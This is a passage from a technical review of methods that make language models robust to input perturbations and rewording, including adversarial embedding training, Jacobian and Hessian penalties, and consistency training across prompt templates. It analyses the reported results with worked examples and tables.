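After K rounds, the optimiser updates the weights with the running total. If δₜ is the perturbation in round t, the objective is

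(1/K) Σₜ loss(X + δₜ)

PGD training needs the same passes as FreeLB but uses only the final perturbation to update the weights. FreeLB keeps the same dropout mask for all K rounds, because changing the mask would make each round attack a different subnetwork. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, RoBERTa-large scored 67.6 without FreeLB, 69.3 with a new mask in each round and 71.1 with the same mask throughout.

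Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on clean text and penalised changes in the prediction. If P is the prediction at X and P_δ the prediction at X + δ, the objective is

loss(X) + λ × (largest value of KL(P‖P_δ) + KL(P_δ‖P) for any δ within ε)

Gradient steps on δ approximate the largest value. The penalty does not depend on the label, so a wrong prediction incurs no penalty if it is stable. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 for each entry of the embeddings. At that size, SMART penalises sensitivity in the worst direction at the clean embeddings, and the perturbed embeddings never come close to those of another word.

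SMART also penalises changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next, so its results reflect both penalties. With BERT-base, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. Jiang and colleagues also report a state-of-the-art result on ANLI, for which people wrote examples that earlier models misclassified. ANLI is harder than ordinary clean data, but its examples are new rather than small changes to existing ones.

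### R3F: random noise with an explicit penalty

The search for the worst perturbation takes extra passes through the network. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced it with random noise z, either Gaussian or uniform. Their method, R3F, minimises

loss(X) + λ [KL(P‖P_z) + KL(P_z‖P)]

where P_z is the prediction at X + z. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, an ordinary training step costs the equivalent of three forward passes, R3F four, and FreeLB or SMART at least six.

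If each entry of z has variance σ², the penalty is to second order

λσ² Σₖ (JᵀHJ)ₖₖ

where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the embeddings. R3F therefore penalises average sensitivity, weighted by the loss Hessian. Unlike the dropout penalty, this has no factor that vanishes when an embedding entry is zero. It also avoids the difficulty Bishop described with training on noise, because one can strengthen the penalty by raising λ without adding more noise.

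Aghajanyan and colleagues were concerned that fine-tuning on one task destroys general features learned in pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of six other tasks. The best result on each task came from either R3F or a version of it that also limits the Lipschitz constant of the final classifier.

R3F also improved summaries of Reddit posts. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 24.2 to 30.3. For news articles, the score rose only from 44.2 to 44.4. On XNLI, an inference test in 15 languages, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.2%. These tests all used clean text.

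### Clean accuracy and replaced words

Better clean accuracy after training on perturbed embeddings is weak evidence of robustness, because R-Drop produces similar gains without perturbing the input, apart from any dropout on the embeddings. The table compares R-Drop with FreeLB on the GLUE validation sets, using RoBERTa-large. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

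| Training | MNLI | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 86.6 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| R-Drop | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 70.0 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 71.1 |

Both methods helped much more on CoLA, which has about 8,500 training examples, than on MNLI, which has about 393,000. Reduced overfitting may therefore account for part of the improvement, although both methods gained only 0.5 points on MRPC, which is even smaller, with 3,700 examples. Because the scores come from separate studies, small differences between the methods mean little.

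Zhu and colleagues also measured robustness directly, but only to perturbed embeddings. They selected examples that all the compared models classified correctly and used 2,000 steps of PGD to find the largest nearby increase in loss. On MRPC, the median increase was 0.0102 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. FreeLB therefore reduced sensitivity to embedding perturbations, but even the ordinary model's loss hardly changed, so the test covered a region with little vulnerability to remove.

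They argue that an attacker who can change embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can change only text. This is true only if the allowed perturbations are large enough to include word replacements. When they checked that PGD reliably found the maximum, they limited the perturbation to 1% of the norm of all the embeddings combined. In a text of 100 tokens whose embeddings have equal norms, spending that entire limit on one token would move its embedding by only 10% of its norm. That is enough to reach another embedding of the same norm only if the angle between them is less than 6 degrees.

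Training on actual word replacements covers larger distances in embedding space than adding noise does. SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms during training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, but it also increased antonym failures.

FreeLB's advantage on clean text may not carry over to instruction-following models. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 on Evol-Instruct, FreeLB raised its win rate, as judged by ChatGPT, only from 62.3% to 63.5%, while NEFTune's random noise raised it to 67.5%. The test instructions were not perturbed.

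## Jacobian penalties on text classifiers and language models

R3F and SMART approximate a derivative penalty by comparing a model's predictions before and after a small change to the input embeddings. A few researchers have penalised the derivatives of text models directly. Most report better accuracy on clean text, but there is less evidence that the penalty lowers sensitivity to changed text, and that evidence comes from tests with random corruption.

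### A penalty at the hidden layer

Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in 2016 to classify sentences. The network gives each word an embedding of 300 numbers, slides 384 filters over windows of three to five words, and keeps each filter's largest response. These responses form the hidden layer h, and one linear layer with weight matrix V turns them into logits. The training objective is

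loss + λ × (length of the gradient of the loss with respect to h)

Because only a linear layer follows h, this gradient is Vᵀ(p − y), where p and y are again the predicted probabilities and the correct label. With two classes, its length is the probability of the wrong class times the distance between the two rows of V. The penalty therefore favours confident, correct predictions and similar rows in V, but it doesn't directly limit how strongly the filters respond to a changed word. Li and colleagues motivate it with the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input, which would include the filters.

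They trained on clean text, then replaced each word of the test text with a placeholder at a probability of up to 30%. MR and SST contain film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and Subj tests whether a sentence is subjective. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on unmasked reviews of a kind not used in training.

| Training | MR, 30% masked | Subj, 30% masked | CR, 30% masked | SST, 30% masked | MR to CR | CR to MR |
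|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 76.5% | 89.8% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Dropout, best rate | 76.8% | 89.9% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| Gradient penalty, best strength | 77.0% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 72.0% | 62.5% |

The penalty performs best in every column, but its lead over dropout is at most 0.6 percentage points. The comparison also slightly favours the penalty, because each column uses the best of four penalty strengths but only three dropout rates. With λ fixed at 0.01 and the dropout rate at 0.5, the lead ranges from zero to 0.5 points. When the network was moved from film reviews to product reviews, dropout alone gained 4.1 points and the penalty gained 4.5.

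A very strong penalty reduced the accuracy lost to masking, but it also lowered accuracy on both clean and masked text. With λ = 1, accuracy on SST fell 4.9 points, from 82.2% on clean text to 77.3% on 30% masked text. Without a regulariser, it fell 6.3 points, from 84.1% to 77.8%.

Training with the penalty took 35 to 40 minutes on a two-core processor, compared with about 30 without it. Li and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise on the embeddings and found much the same pattern as with masked words.

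### Derivative penalties with other aims

In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings while fine-tuning a pretrained model. They wanted more faithful explanations of its predictions. Each explanation scores the tokens by importance, and it is faithful if the highest-scoring tokens are enough to reproduce the prediction and removing them changes it.

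REGEX made explanations more faithful by these measures and took 2.1 times as long to train. But it combined the gradient penalty with virtual adversarial training and a term that aligns the model's attention with the importance scores, so the effect of the gradient penalty alone is unclear. The second measure also improves when removing important tokens changes the prediction more, so it measures sensitivity to the right words, not low sensitivity overall.

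Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, trained a transformer language model on WikiText-103 with a Jacobian penalty, but took the derivatives with respect to the hidden state. In a deep equilibrium model, one layer f replaces a stack of layers. The model solves for a hidden state z such that z = f(z; x), where x is the input. Finding z takes more iterations as training progresses. Penalising the Jacobian of f with respect to z at the solution made the models generally two to three times faster than earlier equilibrium models.

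This penalty can increase or decrease input sensitivity. For scalar x, z and a, if f(z; x) = az + x, the solution of z = f(z; x) is z = x/(1 − a). Changing a from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the derivative of this solution with respect to x from 10 to 2. Changing a from −0.9 to −0.5 reduces the magnitude of the Jacobian of f with respect to z by the same amount, but raises the derivative of the solution from 0.53 to 0.67.

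### How JacHess works

Jukić and Šnajder developed JacHess, which penalises first and second derivatives with respect to the embeddings at every layer of a pretrained model. They write that no earlier regulariser in language processing had directly targeted robustness, but they overlook the hidden-layer penalty of 2016 and REGEX, as well as R3F, which they cite themselves.

The penalty has two parts for each transformer block k. One is the Frobenius norm of Jₖ, the Jacobian of the block's output with respect to the embeddings. The other uses Hessians, here the second derivatives of one entry of the block's output with respect to the embeddings. A block produces thousands of entries, so JacHess draws a small random set of them and computes

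Σₖ λₖ (‖Jₖ‖ + Σ_d ‖Hₖ,d‖)

where d runs over the sampled entries and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The random projections from the section on Jacobian penalties provide an estimate of ‖Jₖ‖. For a Hessian, the algorithm computes the gradient of the entry, multiplies it by a random vector v, and differentiates again. The result is Hv, and if the entries of v are independent standard normal numbers, its squared length averages the squared Frobenius norm of H.

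Penalising second derivatives should help the linear approximation hold further from each embedding, though perhaps not as far as the embedding of a neighbouring token, such as from "film" to "movie".

JacHess can add the penalty to the ordinary loss on labelled examples. It can also alternate between minimising that loss and minimising the penalty alone on unlabelled text. The unlabelled steps don't reward correct answers, so the labelled steps have to keep the model from giving every text the same representation.

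The layer weights λₖ strongly affect performance. Jukić and Šnajder measured each layer's Jacobian norm before fine-tuning and used a softmax to give the largest weights to the layers with the smallest norms. For example, a softmax of the negative norms turns norms of 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With this scheme, Llama-2-7B reached an average score of 0.895 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 0.883 when all the layers had the same weight. Giving the most sensitive layers the largest weights reduced the score to 0.819, below the 0.868 reached without any regulariser. Perhaps the most sensitive layers detect distinctions that the tasks depend on, but the experiment doesn't test this.

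On Llama 2, training took 3.2 times as long when there were as many unlabelled texts as labelled ones. Jukić and Šnajder normally used 1,000 unlabelled texts with up to 10,000 labelled examples, and estimated a factor of 1 + 2.2/10 = 1.22 for the largest training sets. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.6 for MRPC, which has only 3,700 examples.

### Clean accuracy: the contribution of the Hessians

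Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned BERT, three sizes of Meta's OPT model, and Llama-2-7B. For the two largest models, they trained only a small set of added weights. The table gives average GLUE scores, which combine accuracies, F1 scores and correlations. "Logit Jacobian" is the penalty that Hoffman and colleagues used on images, applied here to the embeddings.

| Training | BERT | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
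|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
| Weight decay | 0.758 | 0.706 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| Logit Jacobian, training data | 0.749 | 0.697 | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Logit Jacobian, unlabelled data | 0.753 | 0.704 | 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| JacHess without Hessians, unlabelled data | 0.764 | 0.698 | 0.821 | 0.849 | 0.873 |
| JacHess, training data | 0.765 | 0.724 | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
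| JacHess, unlabelled data | 0.783 | 0.739 | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.895 |

The logit-Jacobian penalty on training data reduced Llama's score by 0.016, while JacHess on unlabelled data raised it by 0.027. Without the Hessian penalty, JacHess raised Llama's score by only 0.005 and made OPT-1.3B slightly worse than no regulariser. Most of the gain thus depends on penalising second derivatives, although a Jacobian penalty with its own tuned strength might have done better. With the Hessian penalty, Llama's score peaked at ten sampled entries per layer and fell to 0.880 with 50.

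Some of the improvement may also come from the unlabelled text. Jukić and Šnajder compared JacHess with a method that continues pretraining on unlabelled text from the task before fine-tuning. That method reached 0.875 with Llama and 0.858 with OPT-6.7B, about as good as or better than JacHess applied to the training data alone.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces sensitivity to changes in the weights instead of the input. The method first perturbs the weights towards a higher loss and then updates them towards flatter minima, as *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) explains in its account of these experiments. It left Llama's score almost unchanged at 0.869.

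All these gains come from fairly small training sets. With at most 10,000 examples, BERT scored 0.700 on MNLI without a regulariser and 0.723 with JacHess. In the SMART experiments, BERT-base reached 84.5% on MNLI after ordinary fine-tuning, so more labelled data would probably help far more than the penalty did.

### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

To test robustness, Jukić and Šnajder replaced between 5% and 20% of the tokens with a special token for unknown words. JacHess had the highest scores at every level of corruption, but it also had the highest scores on clean text, so the fall from clean to corrupted text is more informative. Each fall in the table is the difference between the published scores. In the last three rows, both penalties named use the data shown.

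| Training | Llama-2-7B: clean | 20% corrupted | Fall | OPT-6.7B: clean | 20% corrupted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 0.868 | 0.786 | 0.082 | 0.844 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Weight decay | 0.866 | 0.793 | 0.073 | 0.842 | 0.792 | 0.050 |
| Logit Jacobian, unlabelled data | 0.863 | 0.804 | 0.059 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.051 |
| JacHess, training data | 0.876 | 0.808 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.048 |
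| JacHess, unlabelled data | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.066 | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.057 |

On OPT-6.7B, JacHess with unlabelled data scored 0.026 higher than no regulariser on both clean and corrupted text, so it made the model more accurate but no more stable. On Llama, its advantage grew from 0.027 on clean text to 0.043 on corrupted text, so the model became somewhat more stable. The effect on stability was larger in the small models, where JacHess reduced the fall in score between clean and corrupted text from 0.081 to 0.054 for BERT and to 0.035 for OPT-125M.

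The logit-Jacobian penalty gave Llama the smallest drop in score from clean to corrupted text, although it slightly reduced the clean score. This roughly matches the theory, in which penalising first derivatives lowers sensitivity but also reduces accuracy somewhat. JacHess does better on corrupted text overall because it also improves accuracy on clean text.

These comparisons are valid only if the clean and corrupted scores use the same measures. Jukić and Šnajder describe the corrupted results as "predictive accuracy", whereas the clean results mix several measures. However, they also use that phrase for the clean averages elsewhere, and the two sets of numbers are consistent, so the measures are probably the same. The scores are averages over five runs, and differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

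Random corruption is also much weaker than an attack. There are 4,845 ways to replace four words in a 20-word sentence with the unknown token. If 48 of them change the prediction, a random replacement changes it about 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try them all always succeeds. The unknown token also doesn't resemble ordinary variation in text. Llama 2 breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so the token hardly ever occurs in real input. Replacing a word such as "not" can also remove information that the correct answer depends on, so a change in the prediction may be reasonable.

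Adding Gaussian noise to Llama's embeddings gave a similar result. JacHess stayed ahead as the noise increased, but again it had started ahead.

Tests on text from another source provide some evidence that lower sensitivity helps with natural variation. Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on another with a similar task, such as film reviews from a different collection. The logit-Jacobian penalty improved Llama's score in all six pairings, by 0.008 to 0.020, even though it had reduced the average score on the original tasks. JacHess improved it by 0.014 to 0.071, with the largest gain, from 0.790 to 0.861, when the model was trained on QQP's question pairs and tested on MRPC's paraphrases.

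JacHess also made the models' confidence more accurate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so an answer given a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Llama's average Brier score over six two-class tasks fell from 0.167 to 0.089. More accurate confidence helps in deciding when to trust a prediction, but the tests used unmodified text, so they don't measure sensitivity.

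### Later tests and larger models

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested a layer-wise penalty on small fully connected networks, including two that classified reviews by star rating or sentiment. For each layer, the penalty is

Σᵢ (φ′(zᵢ))² × (squared length of wᵢ)

where wᵢ contains the incoming weights of unit i, zᵢ is the unit's input, and φ′ is the derivative of its activation function. The derivatives of unit i with respect to the layer's input are φ′(zᵢ)wᵢ, so the sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. It is essentially the layer-wise penalty that Gu and Rigazio had proposed for images in 2014.

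Compared with the average of five alternatives, including no regulariser, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on SST-5 and reduced it by 0.02 points on Yelp5. Martnishn classes Yelp5 as "messy" but added no corruption to its text. The reported drops from clean to messy data partly reflect differences between tasks, so they don't measure robustness for text.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, applied a gradient penalty to a robot controller that contains Llama 2. The controller receives an instruction and camera images and chooses a movement. During reinforcement learning, which makes successful actions more likely, they penalised

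min(squared length of the gradient of log π(a|s), G)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a given the observation s, and G is a cap. The penalty is therefore closer to an input-gradient penalty than to one on the full Jacobian. The paper computes the gradient with respect to embeddings from Llama 2, because computing it with respect to the pixels would have taken too much memory and computation. This leaves out any sensitivity that arises between the pixels and the embeddings. The penalty is also constant once the squared gradient exceeds G, so it does nothing to reduce sensitivity at the most sensitive observations.

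Across five kinds of image perturbation, the controller completed 82.5% of its tasks, compared with 80.8% for the reinforcement-learning method it builds on and 80.6% for the original model. The largest improvement was on rotated images, from 79.0% to 82.6%. But Zhang and colleagues also added noise during training and penalised large changes in the controller's average action between updates. Removing either penalty reduced performance in a test with rotated images and noisy movements, so the gradient penalty seems to have helped. Its share of the 1.7-point gain over the reinforcement-learning method is unknown. None of the perturbations changed the wording of the instructions.

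As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of an input-Jacobian penalty on a language model larger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using one on a model that generates text would also require choosing different outputs, because a penalty on every logit would mostly constrain implausible tokens, as in Wei and colleagues' test with the identity matrix.

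## Prompt sensitivity and penalties on inconsistent answers

A language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another with the same meaning. Rewording a prompt changes its embeddings far more than the small perturbations that a Jacobian penalty covers. Most training methods for reducing this prompt sensitivity therefore use real prompts. They train the model on several wordings of each example, and some also penalise it for responding to those wordings differently.

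### Measuring prompt sensitivity

A common measure of prompt sensitivity is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst wording. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which varies only a prompt's formatting, such as its separators, spacing and capital letters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that Sclar's team found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Larger models are also sensitive. In other work from 2024 that Sadrieh cites, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had a gap of 45 points between its best and worst prompts, and its scores varied slightly more across prompts than those of the 7-billion-parameter version.

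PromptSensiScore measures sensitivity for each question as the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. If 9 of 12 prompts lead to the correct answer, 27 of the 66 pairs differ in correctness and the score is 0.41. If all 12 answers are wrong, the score is 0, so a low score is desirable only when accuracy is high.

The accuracy gap between wordings can miss sensitivity that appears in individual questions. If two wordings produce correct answers on opposite halves of the questions, both have an accuracy of 50% and the gap is zero, even though rewording changes whether every answer is correct. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation in individual questions came from such interactions between wording and question. The share was over 70% on ANLI and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Choosing the best wording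 for a whole dataset can't remove this variation.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores tended to have less variation in score between versions, and a linear fit of this relationship had an R² of 0.70.

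Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but some of it follows from how the two quantities are calculated. If ten versions score 95 and one scores 40, the low score reduces the mean from 95 to 90 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 15.8. Some of the rewritten versions also contained unrelated background or deliberately vague wording, so the variation includes responses to changes that may have altered the task.

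### Does a first-order expansion explain the differences?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied the first-order expansion to pairs of equivalent prompts. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that the two prompts produce at some layer, and let g be the gradient, at h₀, of the log-probability of the correct answer's token. To first order, the log-probabilities differ by g·(h₁ − h₀), which is at most

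(length of g) × (distance between h₀ and h₁)

Liu and Chu calculated this product for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates, each a fixed text with slots for the question and the possible answers. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gradient was smaller in later layers, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70, so the product increased. They conclude that equivalent prompts produce different outputs because language models push them apart, whereas image classifiers draw images of the same class together.

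The product is not an upper bound, because it omits higher-order terms, which can dominate over such distances. In the "film" and "movie" example, the product is 0.007, but the score changes by 8. The actual difference in log-probability between any two prompts is also the same whichever layer one uses for the expansion, so growth in the product across layers reflects the estimate rather than the model's sensitivity.

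The comparison with image classifiers is also flawed because Liu and Chu scaled the image features to length 1 but did not scale the language models' features. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 is possible only without scaling. Some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers.

Within each model family, models with a larger average product had a higher PromptSensiScore. But each family had only two or three models, which is too few to establish a correlation.

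Liu and Chu obtained more direct evidence by replacing one prompt's hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt partway through the network. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probabilities that Qwen1.5-4B gave the correct answer originally differed by an average of 2.49 between equivalent prompts, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state reduced the difference to 1.66 a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three-quarters of the way through.

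This confirms that the hidden states carry the effect of the wording, but they would do so whether or not the later layers were close to linear. A test of the expansion would compare the predicted difference with the actual one for each pair. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

They also compared kinds of rewording. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with equivalents. They attribute this to the way typing errors break words into different tokens.

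### From all directions to chosen pairs

If x and x′ are two prompts that should get the same answer, the simplest consistency penalty is the squared distance between the outputs, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖². For a small step e = x′ − x, this is approximately ‖Je‖². Dividing the penalty by ‖e‖² gives a finite-difference estimate of the squared sensitivity in the direction of e. A Jacobian penalty penalises sensitivity in every direction, whereas a consistency penalty compares only the chosen pairs, which can be any distance apart.

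The two-by-two model W from the first section illustrates this selectivity. Suppose that rewording changes only the second input. A pair of inputs one unit apart in that direction gives a consistency penalty of 2, whereas the squared Frobenius norm is 12 because it also includes 10 from the first input. Training can reduce the consistency penalty to zero by setting the second column of W to zero, without weakening the response to the first input. A Jacobian penalty would shrink both columns. But if another rewording changes the first input and no training pair covers it, the consistency penalty does not reduce the model's response to that rewording.

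Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), which Yao Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares probabilities instead of logits. If P and Q are the predictions for two wordings and M is their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence used by PPCL is 0.063 nats for P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.4). For small differences, it is about a quarter of the R-Drop penalty, but R-Drop compares predictions for the same text under two dropout masks, not predictions for two versions of a prompt. For longer answers, PPCL averages the predicted probabilities over all tokens before comparing them, so it can miss differences at individual positions that cancel in the average.

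Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN), which Tianyi Yan and colleagues also introduced in 2024, acts on hidden states. If s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the states for two wordings of the same example, and each s⁻ is the similarity to a different example, the penalty is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

With the recommended τ of 0.05, the penalty is 0.24 when the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and two other examples each have a similarity of 0.8. It rises to 1.10 when all three similarities are equal. CoIN therefore discourages the model from treating every input alike, as does the balanced training that Chen and colleagues tested with synonyms and antonyms.

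### Training on several templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared PPCL and CoIN with simpler ways of training on several templates. They used 48 datasets for training and 11 for testing, with no tasks shared between the two sets. They tested four models without earlier instruction tuning: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.2-1B and Llama3.1-8B. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, they trained only a small set of added weights.

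The simpler methods differ only in how they put the training data into batches:

- Single template: each dataset uses one template throughout.
- All shuffled: examples and templates mix at random.
- All in one batch: every template for an example appears in the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch uses a single template, but the template changes between batches.

The table gives the Rouge-L score for each test dataset with its worst template. Rouge-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

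| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

On Llama3.2-1B, using one template at a time raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 and the average from 0.479 to 0.534. Putting all the templates in one batch raised the worst-template score slightly more, to 0.379, but the average was lower, at 0.524, and the best-template score fell from 0.629 to 0.608. Training with several templates takes more updates, so Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two small models on a single template for five passes. The worst-template scores were only 0.242 on Llama3.2-1B and 0.354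 on Qwen3-0.6B, so most of the gain comes from the variety of templates.

Neither penalty did as well on the small models as the best batching methods. Results on the larger models were mixed. On Qwen3-8B, CoIN had the highest average score, 0.673, but shuffling all the templates reached 0.668. On Llama3.1-8B, only CoIN had a higher worst-template score than single-template training. When Sadrieh and Štefánik instead had the Llama model rank a list of possible answers, PPCL was best, with an average accuracy of 58.7% compared with 54.5% for a single template.

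Sadrieh and Štefánik report that even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of the average score. The upper end appears to come from single-template training. In the published scores, the gap for the other methods in the table was roughly 40% to 47%, averaged over the four models.

Chance accounts for some of this gap, especially on the smaller test sets. One of them, CB, has 56 examples and 15 templates. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each example correctly, independently for every template, its best and worst templates would differ in accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average, even though no template was better than another. Most of the test sets are much larger, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

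### Conflicting updates from different templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the weaker results of mixed batches to conflict between the templates' gradients. They computed a separate weight gradient for each template and found that, for 57% to 64% of the trainable weights, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. This is well below the 94% expected if the signs for the five templates were random. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in broadly the same direction, although averaging them still cancelled almost a fifth of their length.

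*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* contains a method for reducing this cancellation, but it is not independent evidence. It is Sadrieh's master's thesis, which he submitted in July 2026 with Štefánik as a supervisor, and it shares its code with the joint paper. One of its two new methods, Prompt-TIES, processes the gradients in three steps:

1. For each template, set all but the largest gradient entries to zero.
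2. For each weight, choose the sign with the greater total magnitude across templates.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

If three templates have gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for some weight, and the first step keeps all three, the ordinary average is 0.2 but Prompt-TIES uses 0.4. In models with all weights trainable, the two new methods nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question, with little loss of overall accuracy.

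### Why the two penalties did not generalise

Both penalties improved the quantities they targeted, but the improvement did not carry over to what matters at test time. CoIN acts on the hidden state at the last token of the correct answer, where the matching pair was more similar than the other examples by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. At the end of the prompt, before the answer, CoIN's lead shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it was behind the best batching methods.

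This may be because of how the training groups are built. The matching pair has the same correct answer and the other examples have different ones, so a hidden state that records only the answer token can satisfy the penalty without representing the prompt's meaning any better.

PPCL reduced differences between templates on the training tasks but not on new ones. On new examples from the training tasks, the divergence between Llama3.2-1B's predictions at the end of the prompt was 0.109 with a single template, 0.026 with all templates in one batch and 0.024 with PPCL, so most of the reduction came from varying the templates. On the test tasks, the divergence was 0.070 with a single template and 0.088 with PPCL, the highest of all the methods. The single-template model was the most consistent by this measure, although it scored lowest both on average and on its worst template.

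Increasing the weight on the PPCL penalty did not help on Qwen3-0.6B. Results were similar for weights from 0.1 to 10, but at 100 the average score fell from about 0.51 to 0.35 and the worst-template score from 0.36 to 0.11.

Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every model and loss, but tuned PPCL's weight only on the two small models and used CoIN's published settings. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the differences. They also tested only one method of each type, on models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and mostly on tasks with short answers. The results are good evidence that these versions of PPCL and CoIN add little to varied templates, but they do not rule out consistency penalties in general.

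### Perturbing hidden states to imitate paraphrases

A consistency penalty requires someone to supply equivalent prompts. Fu and Barez (*Same Question, Different Words*, 2025) tried to avoid this requirement by perturbing a hidden layer. They had found that the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to lie far from the original prompt in the hidden states of a Llama 2 model. The correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was only 0.36, so distance only weakly predicts which paraphrases will fail.

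Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and find the longest perturbation of a hidden layer that changes the loss on the correct response by no more than ε.
2. Keep the perturbation fixed and train the weights to lower the loss with the perturbation in place.

FreeLB and similar methods maximise the loss within a limit on the perturbation's length, whereas LAP maximises the length within a limit on the change in the loss. LAP's limit rests on the assumption that a paraphrase should not make the correct response much less likely. However, the paraphrases that do so are the ones that most need attention, and the limit excludes perturbations with a similar effect.

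Fu and Barez tested the method on 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked. A language model compared the answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the average win rate over all wordings and the win rate with the worst wording of each request, both in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: average | Llama-3-8B: worst | Mistral-7B: average | Mistral-7B: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
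| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.39 | 1.44 | 12.62 | 0.01 |
| Added paraphrases | 13.75 | 1.77 | 12.38 | 1.64 |
| Consistency between paraphrases | 11.64 | 3.09 | 10.50 | 1.00 |
| Latent adversarial training | 14.98 | 2.04 | 12.06 | 1.38 |
| LAP | 15.48 | 1.99 | 14.05 | 1.59 |

LAP had the highest average on both models, but on Llama it barely exceeded ordinary fine-tuning. Consistency training gave Llama the best worst-case result and the lowest average. With 100 requests, one percentage point is about one request. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, LAP's worst-case win rate was 4.98%. This differs from its result in the table by more than LAP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning there.

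LAP had little effect on general ability. Llama's average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 59.9 to 60.4, while Mistral's fell from 58.7 to 58.4. But Llama's win rate on the original wording of the requests fell from 15.1% to 12.6%.

### Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

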